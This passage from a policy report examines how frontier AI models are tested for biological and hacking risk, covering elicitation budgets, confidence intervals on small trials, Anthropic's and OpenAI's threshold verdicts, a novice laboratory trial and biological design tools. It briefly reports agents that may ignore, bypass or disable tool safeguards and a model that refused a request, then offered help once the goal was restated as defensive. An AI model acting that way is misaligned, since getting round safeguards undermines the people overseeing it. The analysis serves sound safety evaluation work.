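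Even where repetition helps, one long attempt may work better than many short ones. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make ten attempts at AISI's range with 10 million each, but no model has finished it with so few. A single attempt using all 100 million would have a much better chance.

### Whether expert testers exaggerate the danger

OpenAI's researchers had the company's best training methods, specialised data and a very large computing budget. Most people who want to cause harm have none of these. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. One could therefore object that expert elicitation measures what AI companies can do with their own models and exaggerates the threat from everyone else.

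Some evidence from biology suggests that a good written answer from a model doesn't guarantee that a beginner can carry it out in the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant improvement overall, although models of that period had done well on written tests.

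So many people in the trial failed to complete the work, with or without AI, that a real difference would have been hard to detect, though AI appeared to help with individual steps. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the trial can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

Another problem with the objection is that not every attacker needs an expert's skills. Once a model's weights are published, one skilled person can modify the model and share the result with everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models. Some of the most effective elicitation takes no expertise, since anyone with a few hundred dollars can buy longer runs and more attempts.

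Experts can also underestimate what attackers will achieve. A test team works on a model for weeks, while outsiders may have years to improve their methods. AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold lowers some of its scores.

The objection matters more when the user, rather than the model, does the difficult part. If a model carries out a network attack by itself, the user's skill matters less, and a result from expert testers is a fair guide to what others could obtain. But if a person has to culture a virus, the same kind of result can greatly overstate what novices could do. Trials with real novices would be the best correction, but Marshall and colleagues describe them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A company can't run one for every new model. A reasonable compromise is to use expert elicitation to find out what the model can provide, and occasional trials to estimate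 how much of it novices can use.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers elicitation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the computing budget, rate limits, scaffold or tools.

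A provider that tests only for normal use would therefore fall short of the Code, even if its product description were accurate. The Code also partly answers the objection about expert testers, because it ties the testing effort to what misusers could do. A provider with good reason to expect only poorly equipped attackers could justify a less elaborate test than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. This would be hard to justify for a model with published weights, since well-equipped attackers can download them too.

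The words "state of the art" mean that the required effort grows as methods improve. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that were typical in hacking tests. A small budget that was standard when the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) in July 2025 could now count as under-elicitation. The Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk, but many results have changed with a larger budget, so a provider should be cautious about relying on that exception for a capable model.

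The Code also asks signatories to keep assessing whether their safeguards work, so they need safeguard tests as well as capability tests.

The Future of Life Institute found that developers already report some of these methods, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some weapons tests. For a task with a 5% success rate, five independent attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success, while twenty give 64%. Five attempts are therefore too few if the attacker in the threat model could easily make twenty and check the results.

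## From test results to a verdict on the threshold

Testers can't let a novice try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help, so they use proxy evaluations, which are tests whose scores stand in for the harmful ability. Someone then has to decide whether the scores put the model over a threshold that the company has defined in words, such as "significantly help". At OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision-makers weigh the scores against other evidence, and their verdict often depends on what they assume when that evidence is unclear.

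### How a score becomes a label

OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can run on every new model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold, such as the 80% mark on the laboratory questions it gave Astra. Staff then look for evidence that supports or undermines the scores, for example by asking specialists to probe the model or by having outside evaluators run longer studies. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also takes into account how sound the tests were.

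The labels Anthropic gives its models can be only loosely connected to their test scores, as the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 illustrates. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, and released the same model to the public with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. To help assess whether the model had reached CB-1, the level for known weapons, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test, each with a score that it would consider notable.

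| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions with images) | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Success for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 |

Mythos 5 missed two of the four marks, but Anthropic still classified it as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Anthropic did not think the score of 0.77 showed a real weakness, because two earlier Claude models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the same task. It found that Mythos 5 had lost points by giving shorter answers, which left out small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. Anthropic also based the classification on expert testers' high ratings of the model and on having been unable to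 rule out CB-1 for weaker models.

### Why a high score proves less than a low one

A proxy evaluation usually tests one of the many skills an attacker would need. If a model can't find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't guide a beginner through that procedure. Even if it can, the beginner may still contaminate the sample or fail to obtain the materials. OpenAI therefore treats some of its tests as able to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but not to establish that it has.

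The gap is especially wide in biology. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and find that most existing tests cover planning and part of the laboratory work. They found no test that covers all six stages, that several organisations have validated, and that today's models have not yet mastered. A near-perfect score on planning questions therefore does not measure how much the model would help with the stages where the main barriers are materials and practical skill.

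A low score rules out a danger only if the attacker needs the skill tested. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is more than one way to acquire dangerous material, so Mythos 5's poor result on the DNA-screening test is weak reassurance. A low score may also reflect refusals or poor elicitation rather than a lack of skill.

Tests also become less useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold as models improve. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%, Anterola and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 at about 35% and GPT-5 at about 41% in 2025. Once every leading model scores above a test's cutoff, the test can no longer rule out that any of them has reached the threshold. Developers then have to rely more on panels of human specialists, which are small and slow.

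### What ten attempts can show

Hacking tests avoid part of this problem because a model can carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. But each attempt can use many tokens, so testers often make only ten, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which they calculate with a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. One standard version is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the success rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have only a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which a result that high, or higher, would have only a 2.5% chance. If a model never succeeds in n runs, the upper end is

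1 − 0.025^(1/n)

A model that fails ten runs in a row might still have a true success rate of about 31%. Two successes in ten runs give an interval of roughly 3% to 56%. Testers would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%.

In their summary of AISI's 32-step network attack, Anterola and colleagues give a success rate below 5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed all 15 of its runs, and for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which each failed all ten. That is more precise than the failures alone can justify, since they are compatible with rates of up to about 22% for Opus 4.5 and 31% for the other two. The models also completed no more than half of the steps on average, which is separate evidence that such high rates are unlikely.

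The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for a token budget that is too small, so Anterola and colleagues would also set the budget and the testing software in advance.

### A rule that one success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues want every developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the network attack is distinguishable from zero. They don't want the outcome to depend on "a single noisy draw", so they base the rule on the Clopper–Pearson interval. After a number of runs chosen beforehand, a model crosses the threshold if the lower end of its interval is above zero.

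This does not guard against a lucky run, because any single success satisfies it. After one success in n runs, the lower end of the interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is above zero however many runs there are. It is about 0.25% for one success in ten and 0.0025% for one in a thousand. Only a model that never succeeds has a lower end of exactly zero. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and calculating the interval adds nothing to the decision. A different statistical method would not help, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed, so even one genuine success proves that the rate is above zero.

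Luck still affects whether a model with a low success rate succeeds during the test. The table compares the proposed rule with a stricter version in which the lower end of the interval has to be above 5%. The stricter version requires three successes in ten runs, or seven in fifty.

| True success rate | Chance of crossing: proposed rule, 10 runs | Chance of crossing: stricter rule, 10 runs | Chance of crossing: stricter rule, 50 runs |
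|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 90% |
| 40% | 99% | 83% | Over 99% |

Under the proposed rule, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs. With five runs the chance would be 23%, and with a hundred it would be over 99%. A developer that chose its own number of runs could therefore make the rule much weaker. The stricter version avoids most alarms about weak models, but with only ten runs it would miss two-thirds of the models that succeed 20% of the time.

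Acting on the first success is defensible for a safety rule because an attacker can often try again, and because Anterola and colleagues regard the change from no completions to some as important in itself. But a single false success would also trigger the rule. If cheating or a marking error produced a false success in 1% of runs, a model that couldn't carry out the attack would still cross the threshold in about 10% of ten-run tests. Checking the record of every successful run would protect against this, but the confidence interval does not.

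### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the novice trial that Marshall and colleagues summarise, which is the most direct public evidence for biology. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample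 came from.

The main outcome was success in all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group managed this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

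Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that an average effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. That is a useful rough limit for these participants and models, but it depends on a statistical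 model that they chose afterwards.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of written work. In the written study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like.

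Models from 2026 may make fewer of the DNA errors that held people back. Mythos 5, for example, matched leading human specialists on a short exercise in designing RNA sequences. But better answers might not improve a beginner's lab technique, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

The trial is also weak evidence about motivated misusers. The participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Someone determined to succeed could do all of these things and keep going for longer than eight weeks, so the trial may understate what they could achieve. It may also overstate it, because the participants had a laboratory and materials ready for them, attempted the stages as separate tasks and didn't have to hide what they were doing. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences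 matter more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

### Labels applied as a precaution

Two of the models available to the participants already had stricter safeguards because their developers could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model with its stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

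The novice trial doesn't settle whether those decisions were right. It provides no clear evidence that either model enabled novices, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI does this for a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, some legitimate biologists get unnecessary refusals, but failing to do it for one that has could make a dangerous model available without adequate safeguards.

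This approach also makes the label hard to remove. A later model would need unusually strong evidence of harmlessness to get a lower label than its predecessors, and testing better models rarely produces such evidence. By April 2026, OpenAI was also treating GPT-5.5 as High, while describing its biological uplift as "modest".

### Anthropic's higher threshold

Anthropic applies the CB-1 label unless there is compelling evidence against it. It did not use the same default for CB-2, the level for new weapons. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2 but had not crossed it.

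The best evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in defending rice crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

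If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance, so the exercise doesn't show that non-specialists with the model outperform specialists. It is better evidence that the specialists had lost much of their usual advantage, which matters for CB-2 because that threshold concerns replacing rare expertise. But every team used the model, so Anthropic can't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been on this task without it.

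Other exercises, however, exposed weaknesses in the model. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Specialists found that the model rarely produced truly new ideas and often carried out a flawed plan even after noticing the flaw. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. It also acknowledged that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

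The wording of the threshold mattered at least as much as the evidence. Until Anthropic narrowed it in May 2026, the CB-2 threshold covered significant help to expert-backed teams in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, that "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken at face value. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

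Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold on that literal reading. Anthropic believes that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. Anthropic had a good reason to change the wording, since a threshold that many existing models meet can't be used to identify the unusually dangerous ones. But the change came only weeks before the release of a model that the earlier text would seem to cover, which makes the verdict harder to trust.

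Despite the negative verdict, the concern behind the threshold led Anthropic to add filters to Fable 5 that pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and to begin planning separate access for vetted researchers. It judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low but higher than for any of its previous models.

Anthropic has reached the same pair of verdicts on later Claude models. It treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July, and in September it did the same for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Some verdicts also draw on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not go beyond the capabilities of its most capable predecessor. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, it may repeat the mistake with the weaker ones.

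### Judgment or fixed rules

Mythos 5's score of 0.77 shows why a company might want to keep some discretion. A rule that required a model to meet every mark would have found that Anthropic's most capable model did not reach CB-1, partly because it wrote shorter answers. Fixed marks can also give too much weight to tiny differences. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved the quality of written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of Anthropic's mark of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so all these differences could be noise.

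The case for fixed rules is that outsiders can check whether a company has followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' policies against established practice in risk management, and the median score was 18%. One reason for the low scores was the use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept a commitment. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a framework that leaves the verdict to the developer's judgment contains few requirements the developer could break.

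The judgment also depends on who makes it. The company selects the experts, often very few of them. In one of the Mythos 5 trials, seven chemists used the model and three worked without it. The company also has a product waiting for release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model in February 2026 but thought that the process behind it was "breaking down".

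A fixed rule shared between companies would also treat similar models alike. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's network attack test, but only GPT-5.5 received a formal risk label for hacking, because Anthropic had no hacking threshold.

A company could use fixed rules to apply the stricter label and judgment to add protection beyond what the rules require. To overrule a high score and choose the lower label, it would have to publish its reasons and let an outside reviewer examine the unpublished evidence. Some harmless models would get the stricter label, but a company could no longer avoid it through a private decision. This could work for hacking, where a model can attempt a complete simulated attack. It would be much harder for new biological weapons, because no existing test is good enough to base a fixed rule on. Until such a test exists, the verdict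 will depend on expert judgment, which makes it more important that some of the experts are independent of the company.

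## Biological design tools as a hard case

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their biological thresholds for general-purpose models, which people use by typing requests. Biologists also use specialised models, often called biological design tools, that learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and predict how molecules will behave or propose new ones. These tools are hard to label because nearly all of them have a legitimate scientific purpose, and because AI agents may soon operate them for people who couldn't use them alone.

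### What the tools do

AlphaFold, probably the best-known example, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Other tools design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which can help develop drugs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

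*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a post about a report from the US National Academies, says biological design tools have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Genome models have designed complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has reported making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

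Developers usually describe a tool by its scientific function, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but an accurate description can still reveal little about misuse. A vaccine maker wants to know which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, and so might someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Drug-discovery models normally avoid toxic molecules. In 2022, researchers reported that they had changed one to seek toxicity instead, and that it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

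Computing power is a poor substitute for a description of what a biological tool can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that it is unclear how much computing power matters for these tools. Many need only modest amounts, so the AI Act's compute threshold would probably miss most of them.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates individual tools. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation, and found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts. They chose 57 leading tools for detailed assessment.

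The researchers scored each of the 57 tools for misuse-relevant capability, which is how far its functions could contribute to harm. They also scored each for maturity and availability, which is how well developed the tool is and how easy it is to get. They then combined the two scores into one of three results. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of Red and Amber tools.

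| Result | Tools | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The index includes availability in its rating, whereas OpenAI mostly considers it afterwards. A powerful tool that only a few researchers can use may therefore get a less severe rating than an equally powerful one that anyone can download. The rating could also change as soon as the developer published the weights.

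Eight of the 13 tools rated Red (61.5%) were fully open. That share is high partly because openness makes a Red rating more likely. More worryingly, the researchers found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility. Developers don't seem to have restricted the more dangerous tools any more than the others.

The researchers selected the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the 23% figure doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the study, so the ratings may go out of date quickly. RAND is building an observatory to assess new tools as they emerge and a calculator that developers can use to rate their own.

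Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out that the public index doesn't name the 57 tools. This avoids giving misusers a list of tools to download. But outsiders can't check the ratings, and a university that hosts one of the tools can't look it up.

### Why so few tools have safeguards

In a separate survey of 375 biological tools, cited by Bengio and colleagues, only 3% (about 11) had any safeguards. The distinction between a model with and without safeguards, which matters so much for GPT-6 Astra, therefore makes no difference for most biological tools. The survey doesn't show how many dangerous tools lack protection, since software that only sorts or checks data may not need any.

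Biological design tools are a hard case partly because they usually can't refuse requests the way a chatbot can. A chatbot receives a request in words, while a protein or genome model typically receives a sequence and returns a sequence or a prediction, with no sign of what the user wants it for. Chan and colleagues conclude that most protection has to come from outside the model, through controlling the training data, limiting access and checking the output.

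Evo 2 is a leading genome model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a safeguard. Other researchers later partly undid this by training the model further, which gave it a modest version of one of the missing abilities.

### Tiers that change with context

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed risk tiers for ten biological uses of AI, based on capability, accessibility and potential consequences together. The table gives some examples.

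| Tier | Examples | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gene editing, automated laboratory experiments | Authorisation by a laboratory or a responsible person |
| Moderate to high | Predicting biological risk | Limits on access |
| Moderate | Protein design, drug screening | Checks on the output or on how people use it |
| Low | Data analysis, library screening | Data governance and compliance review |

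Tools that predict biological risk are meant for defence, since they help people recognise dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues still place them in a higher tier than protein design, because a misuser could use the same predictions to find hazardous designs. An assessor who considered only the intended purpose would probably have put them in the lowest tier.

Protein design is in the moderate tier by itself, but it moves to a higher tier if the user can also have DNA made, works inside a trusted laboratory, or has an autonomous system to do the work. The same tool can therefore change tier without changes to its code. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing.

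A tier that depends on context is hard to assign at release because the developer can't know what other people will connect the tool to. Chan and colleagues describe their tiers as a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. They also give no rule for how far a change in context should raise a tier, so two assessors who agree on all the facts could still assign different tiers.

The index is clearer about a particular tool on a particular date. But Zakaria acknowledges that static categories miss risks that arise when people combine capabilities in new ways. One compromise would be to publish a basic tier with a list of changes that would require reassessment, much as OpenAI does for major changes in a release condition.

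### When an agent operates the tool

Developers built many of these tools for specialists. The user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, often write some code, and interpret a technical result. A beginner who downloads a Red tool may get nothing useful from it. An assessor who assumes that beginners will work alone could therefore reasonably be less concerned.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains how AI agents could take over much of this work. An agent can make a tool more accessible without discovering any new biology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of CLTR predicts that people will send biology questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language.

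OpenAI's High threshold largely concerns novices creating known threats, and its Critical threshold largely concerns experts developing new ones. A novice whose AI agent can run advanced design tools doesn't fit either description exactly, although a system that enabled a novice to develop a new threat would presumably enable an expert to do so too.

Testing the agent and the tool separately can miss what the two can do together, so the Forum recommends evaluating the combination. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a tool. Monitoring has to cover sequences of actions, because the warning signs may not appear in any single request.

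### RAND's tests of agents

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested whether agents could manage the first steps. They used four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

The agents first had to choose suitable tools. Thirty-two questions were about which tool performs a given function, and another 29 described a biological goal that involved some risk. The researchers asked each question twice, once with a list of 53 tools and once without. With the list, six of the seven models scored above 80% on the questions about function. They did slightly worse without it.

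All seven models did worse on the questions about risky goals. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, especially for the closed models, but accuracy was also lower on the questions the models answered. The researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the second set may have been harder.

The agents then used two tools that the index had marked as high priority. One predicts which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, and the other designs proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of each task.

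With the first tool, the agents had to reproduce calculations from a published paper. Many of the models that agreed to try succeeded in most, but not all, of their attempts. With the second tool, the agents had to redesign a protein and pass six basic checks. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this for a harmless fluorescent protein, though not every time, and the best open-weight models were about as reliable.

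Most failures came from mistakes in running the software or handling data. Grok 4.3, for example, often abandoned the design task because it wrongly concluded that its computer was too weak. Lee and colleagues think an attentive user could have corrected many of the agents' errors even without knowing the tool, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of expertise. The extra detail helped with the fluorescent protein but made no consistent difference elsewhere. The more cautious explanation is that the added biology didn't address the mistakes the agents were making, though the result might also suggest that the user's expertise no longer matters much.

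Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either refused most tasks involving viral proteins or had them blocked by content filters. Lee and colleagues call such refusals "a brittle defensive measure" because they depend heavily on what the user reveals about the goal. In one case, a model refused a request, then offered to help if the user restated the goal as defensive. A safeguard that relies on the user's stated purpose has much the same weakness as a label that relies on the provider's stated purpose.

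The study was done entirely on computers, with simplified tasks. Nobody made the redesigned proteins or checked whether they would work, and the agents didn't have to sort good designs from bad ones, as a real project would require. The tasks were also too easy to show whether the open-weight models really match the closed ones. Because the study had no comparison group of people working without an agent, it doesn't measure uplift.

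Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with novices found no significant improvement.

### Open science and tiered access

Biologists have good reasons to publish their tools. Other researchers can check an open model, adapt it to a neglected disease, and use it without asking permission. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND wants to protect some of the tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances. Chan and colleagues warn that indiscriminate limits would sacrifice medical and defensive value "that is itself a form of biosecurity".

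The index suggests that strict controls could be fairly narrow. If they applied only to Red tools, they would not affect 44 of the 57. But they could still hinder beneficial work, because some of the riskiest tools may also be among the most useful. The immune-escape tool that RAND tested, for example, could help people design vaccines.

Tiered access is meant to reduce that drawback. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, has proposed a managed-access framework for biological AI tools that combines risk levels with tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. A low-risk tool could remain free to download, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted researchers or through a developer-controlled interface. Google DeepMind already limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers.

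Giving vetted researchers access to a tool through an interface answers the objection better than a choice between publishing the tool and withholding it, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a professor at a well-known university is easier to vet than a small laboratory the vetting team has never heard of. Vetting also does little to stop a malicious insider at a trusted institution. Researchers who can use a model only through an interface can't fully inspect or modify it.

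Access limits may also be less effective than they look. The Forum warns that agents could recreate some functions of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether an openly released model gives a misuser much more than published sequences and search tools do. If it adds little, restrictions would burden researchers without improving safety much.

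Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favoured if-then thresholds based on measurable indicators, even where nobody can fully quantify the risk. For biological tools, such a threshold matters most before the first release, because a developer can loosen the restrictions on a tool later if it proves harmless.

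## Whether intended-use definitions misclassify systems

Tools that predict biological risk exist for defence, but a label based on that purpose alone would miss what they offer a misuser. The general argument against intended-use definitions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A risk label should track the harm a system makes possible.
2. Some of that harm comes from uses the provider never intended.
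3. Those uses can draw on abilities that never appear in the intended use.
4. A label fixed by intended use can therefore be too low.

### Whether the premises hold

The harm a system makes possible is best read as expected harm, which weighs each kind of harm by how likely it is. A kitchen knife makes murder possible, but few people want to license kitchen knives, because nearly everyone uses them to cook. Some labels also serve a different purpose. "High-risk" in the AI Act mostly identifies products that need more care in areas such as hiring and credit, so a chatbot without that label isn't misclassified just because it can provide dangerous information about pathogens. The missing label doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe, however. Labels that decide how closely a developer must guard a model against severe harm should reflect the harm the model makes possible.

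Unintended uses of AI can cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a Harvard student who in 2019 used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student confessed. The paper defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and acknowledges that people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Its examples include the Chinese government's use of facial recognition against the Uyghur population. A supplier could honestly state that this is the system's intended use, so the line between intended use and misuse doesn't always separate good uses from bad ones.

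Some systems have abilities that never appear in their intended use. A clear example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that researchers turned towards toxic molecules. A chemist using it as intended would see only candidates that the model predicted to be safe, so an assessor who judged it by its ordinary output would have concluded that it avoids toxic molecules. Yet the researchers needed only a 2015 laptop to generate them.

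Some misuse requires only skills that the intended use also requires. Writing a fraudulent email that imitates a colleague, for example, takes the same skill as writing a good marketing email. An ordinary product test fully shows that skill, but an assessor using an intended-use definition has no reason to count it as dangerous. To classify the system correctly, the assessor would have to consider who else might want persuasive emails, which more demanding tests of the model wouldn't show.

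The intended use of a narrow program built on a weak model, such as one that only ranks job applicants, covers nearly everything the program can do. The argument that intended-use definitions misclassify systems therefore applies to general-purpose models and to specialised tools with a dangerous second use, but gives little reason to distrust intended-use labels elsewhere. It also doesn't justify replacing intended use with adversarial misuse everywhere, because a test for weapons misuse would not detect discrimination by a program that ranks applicants.

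### What a restriction costs legitimate users

People can misuse almost any product. A criminal can write a ransom note with a word processor or plan a burglary with a map, so an assessor who assumes a determined enough criminal could label every product dangerous. That label would be useless to buyers and regulators, and acting on it would hinder good uses along with harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which they say applies to nearly every attempt to stop misuse, and they suggest estimating it with two ratios.

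Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average benefit per use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on uses caught)

(One sentence in their paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but this version, from their equation, fits the rest of their reasoning.) Multiplying the two gives the harm that a restriction prevents for each unit of benefit it destroys. A restriction is worth having if the product is above 1, leaving aside the cost of running it.

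Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a system a million times, gaining $1 each time, and another person misuses it, causing $100,000 of damage. The Value Ratio is 0.1, meaning the system does ten times as much good as harm. The table compares three responses, assuming each one completely stops the uses it catches.

| Response | Misuse stopped | Legitimate use stopped | Targetedness Ratio | Harm prevented per $1 of benefit lost |
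|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system | 100% | 100% | 1 | $0.10 |
| Crude filter | 50% | 10% | 5 | $0.50 |
| Precise filter | 80% | 1% | 80 | $8 |

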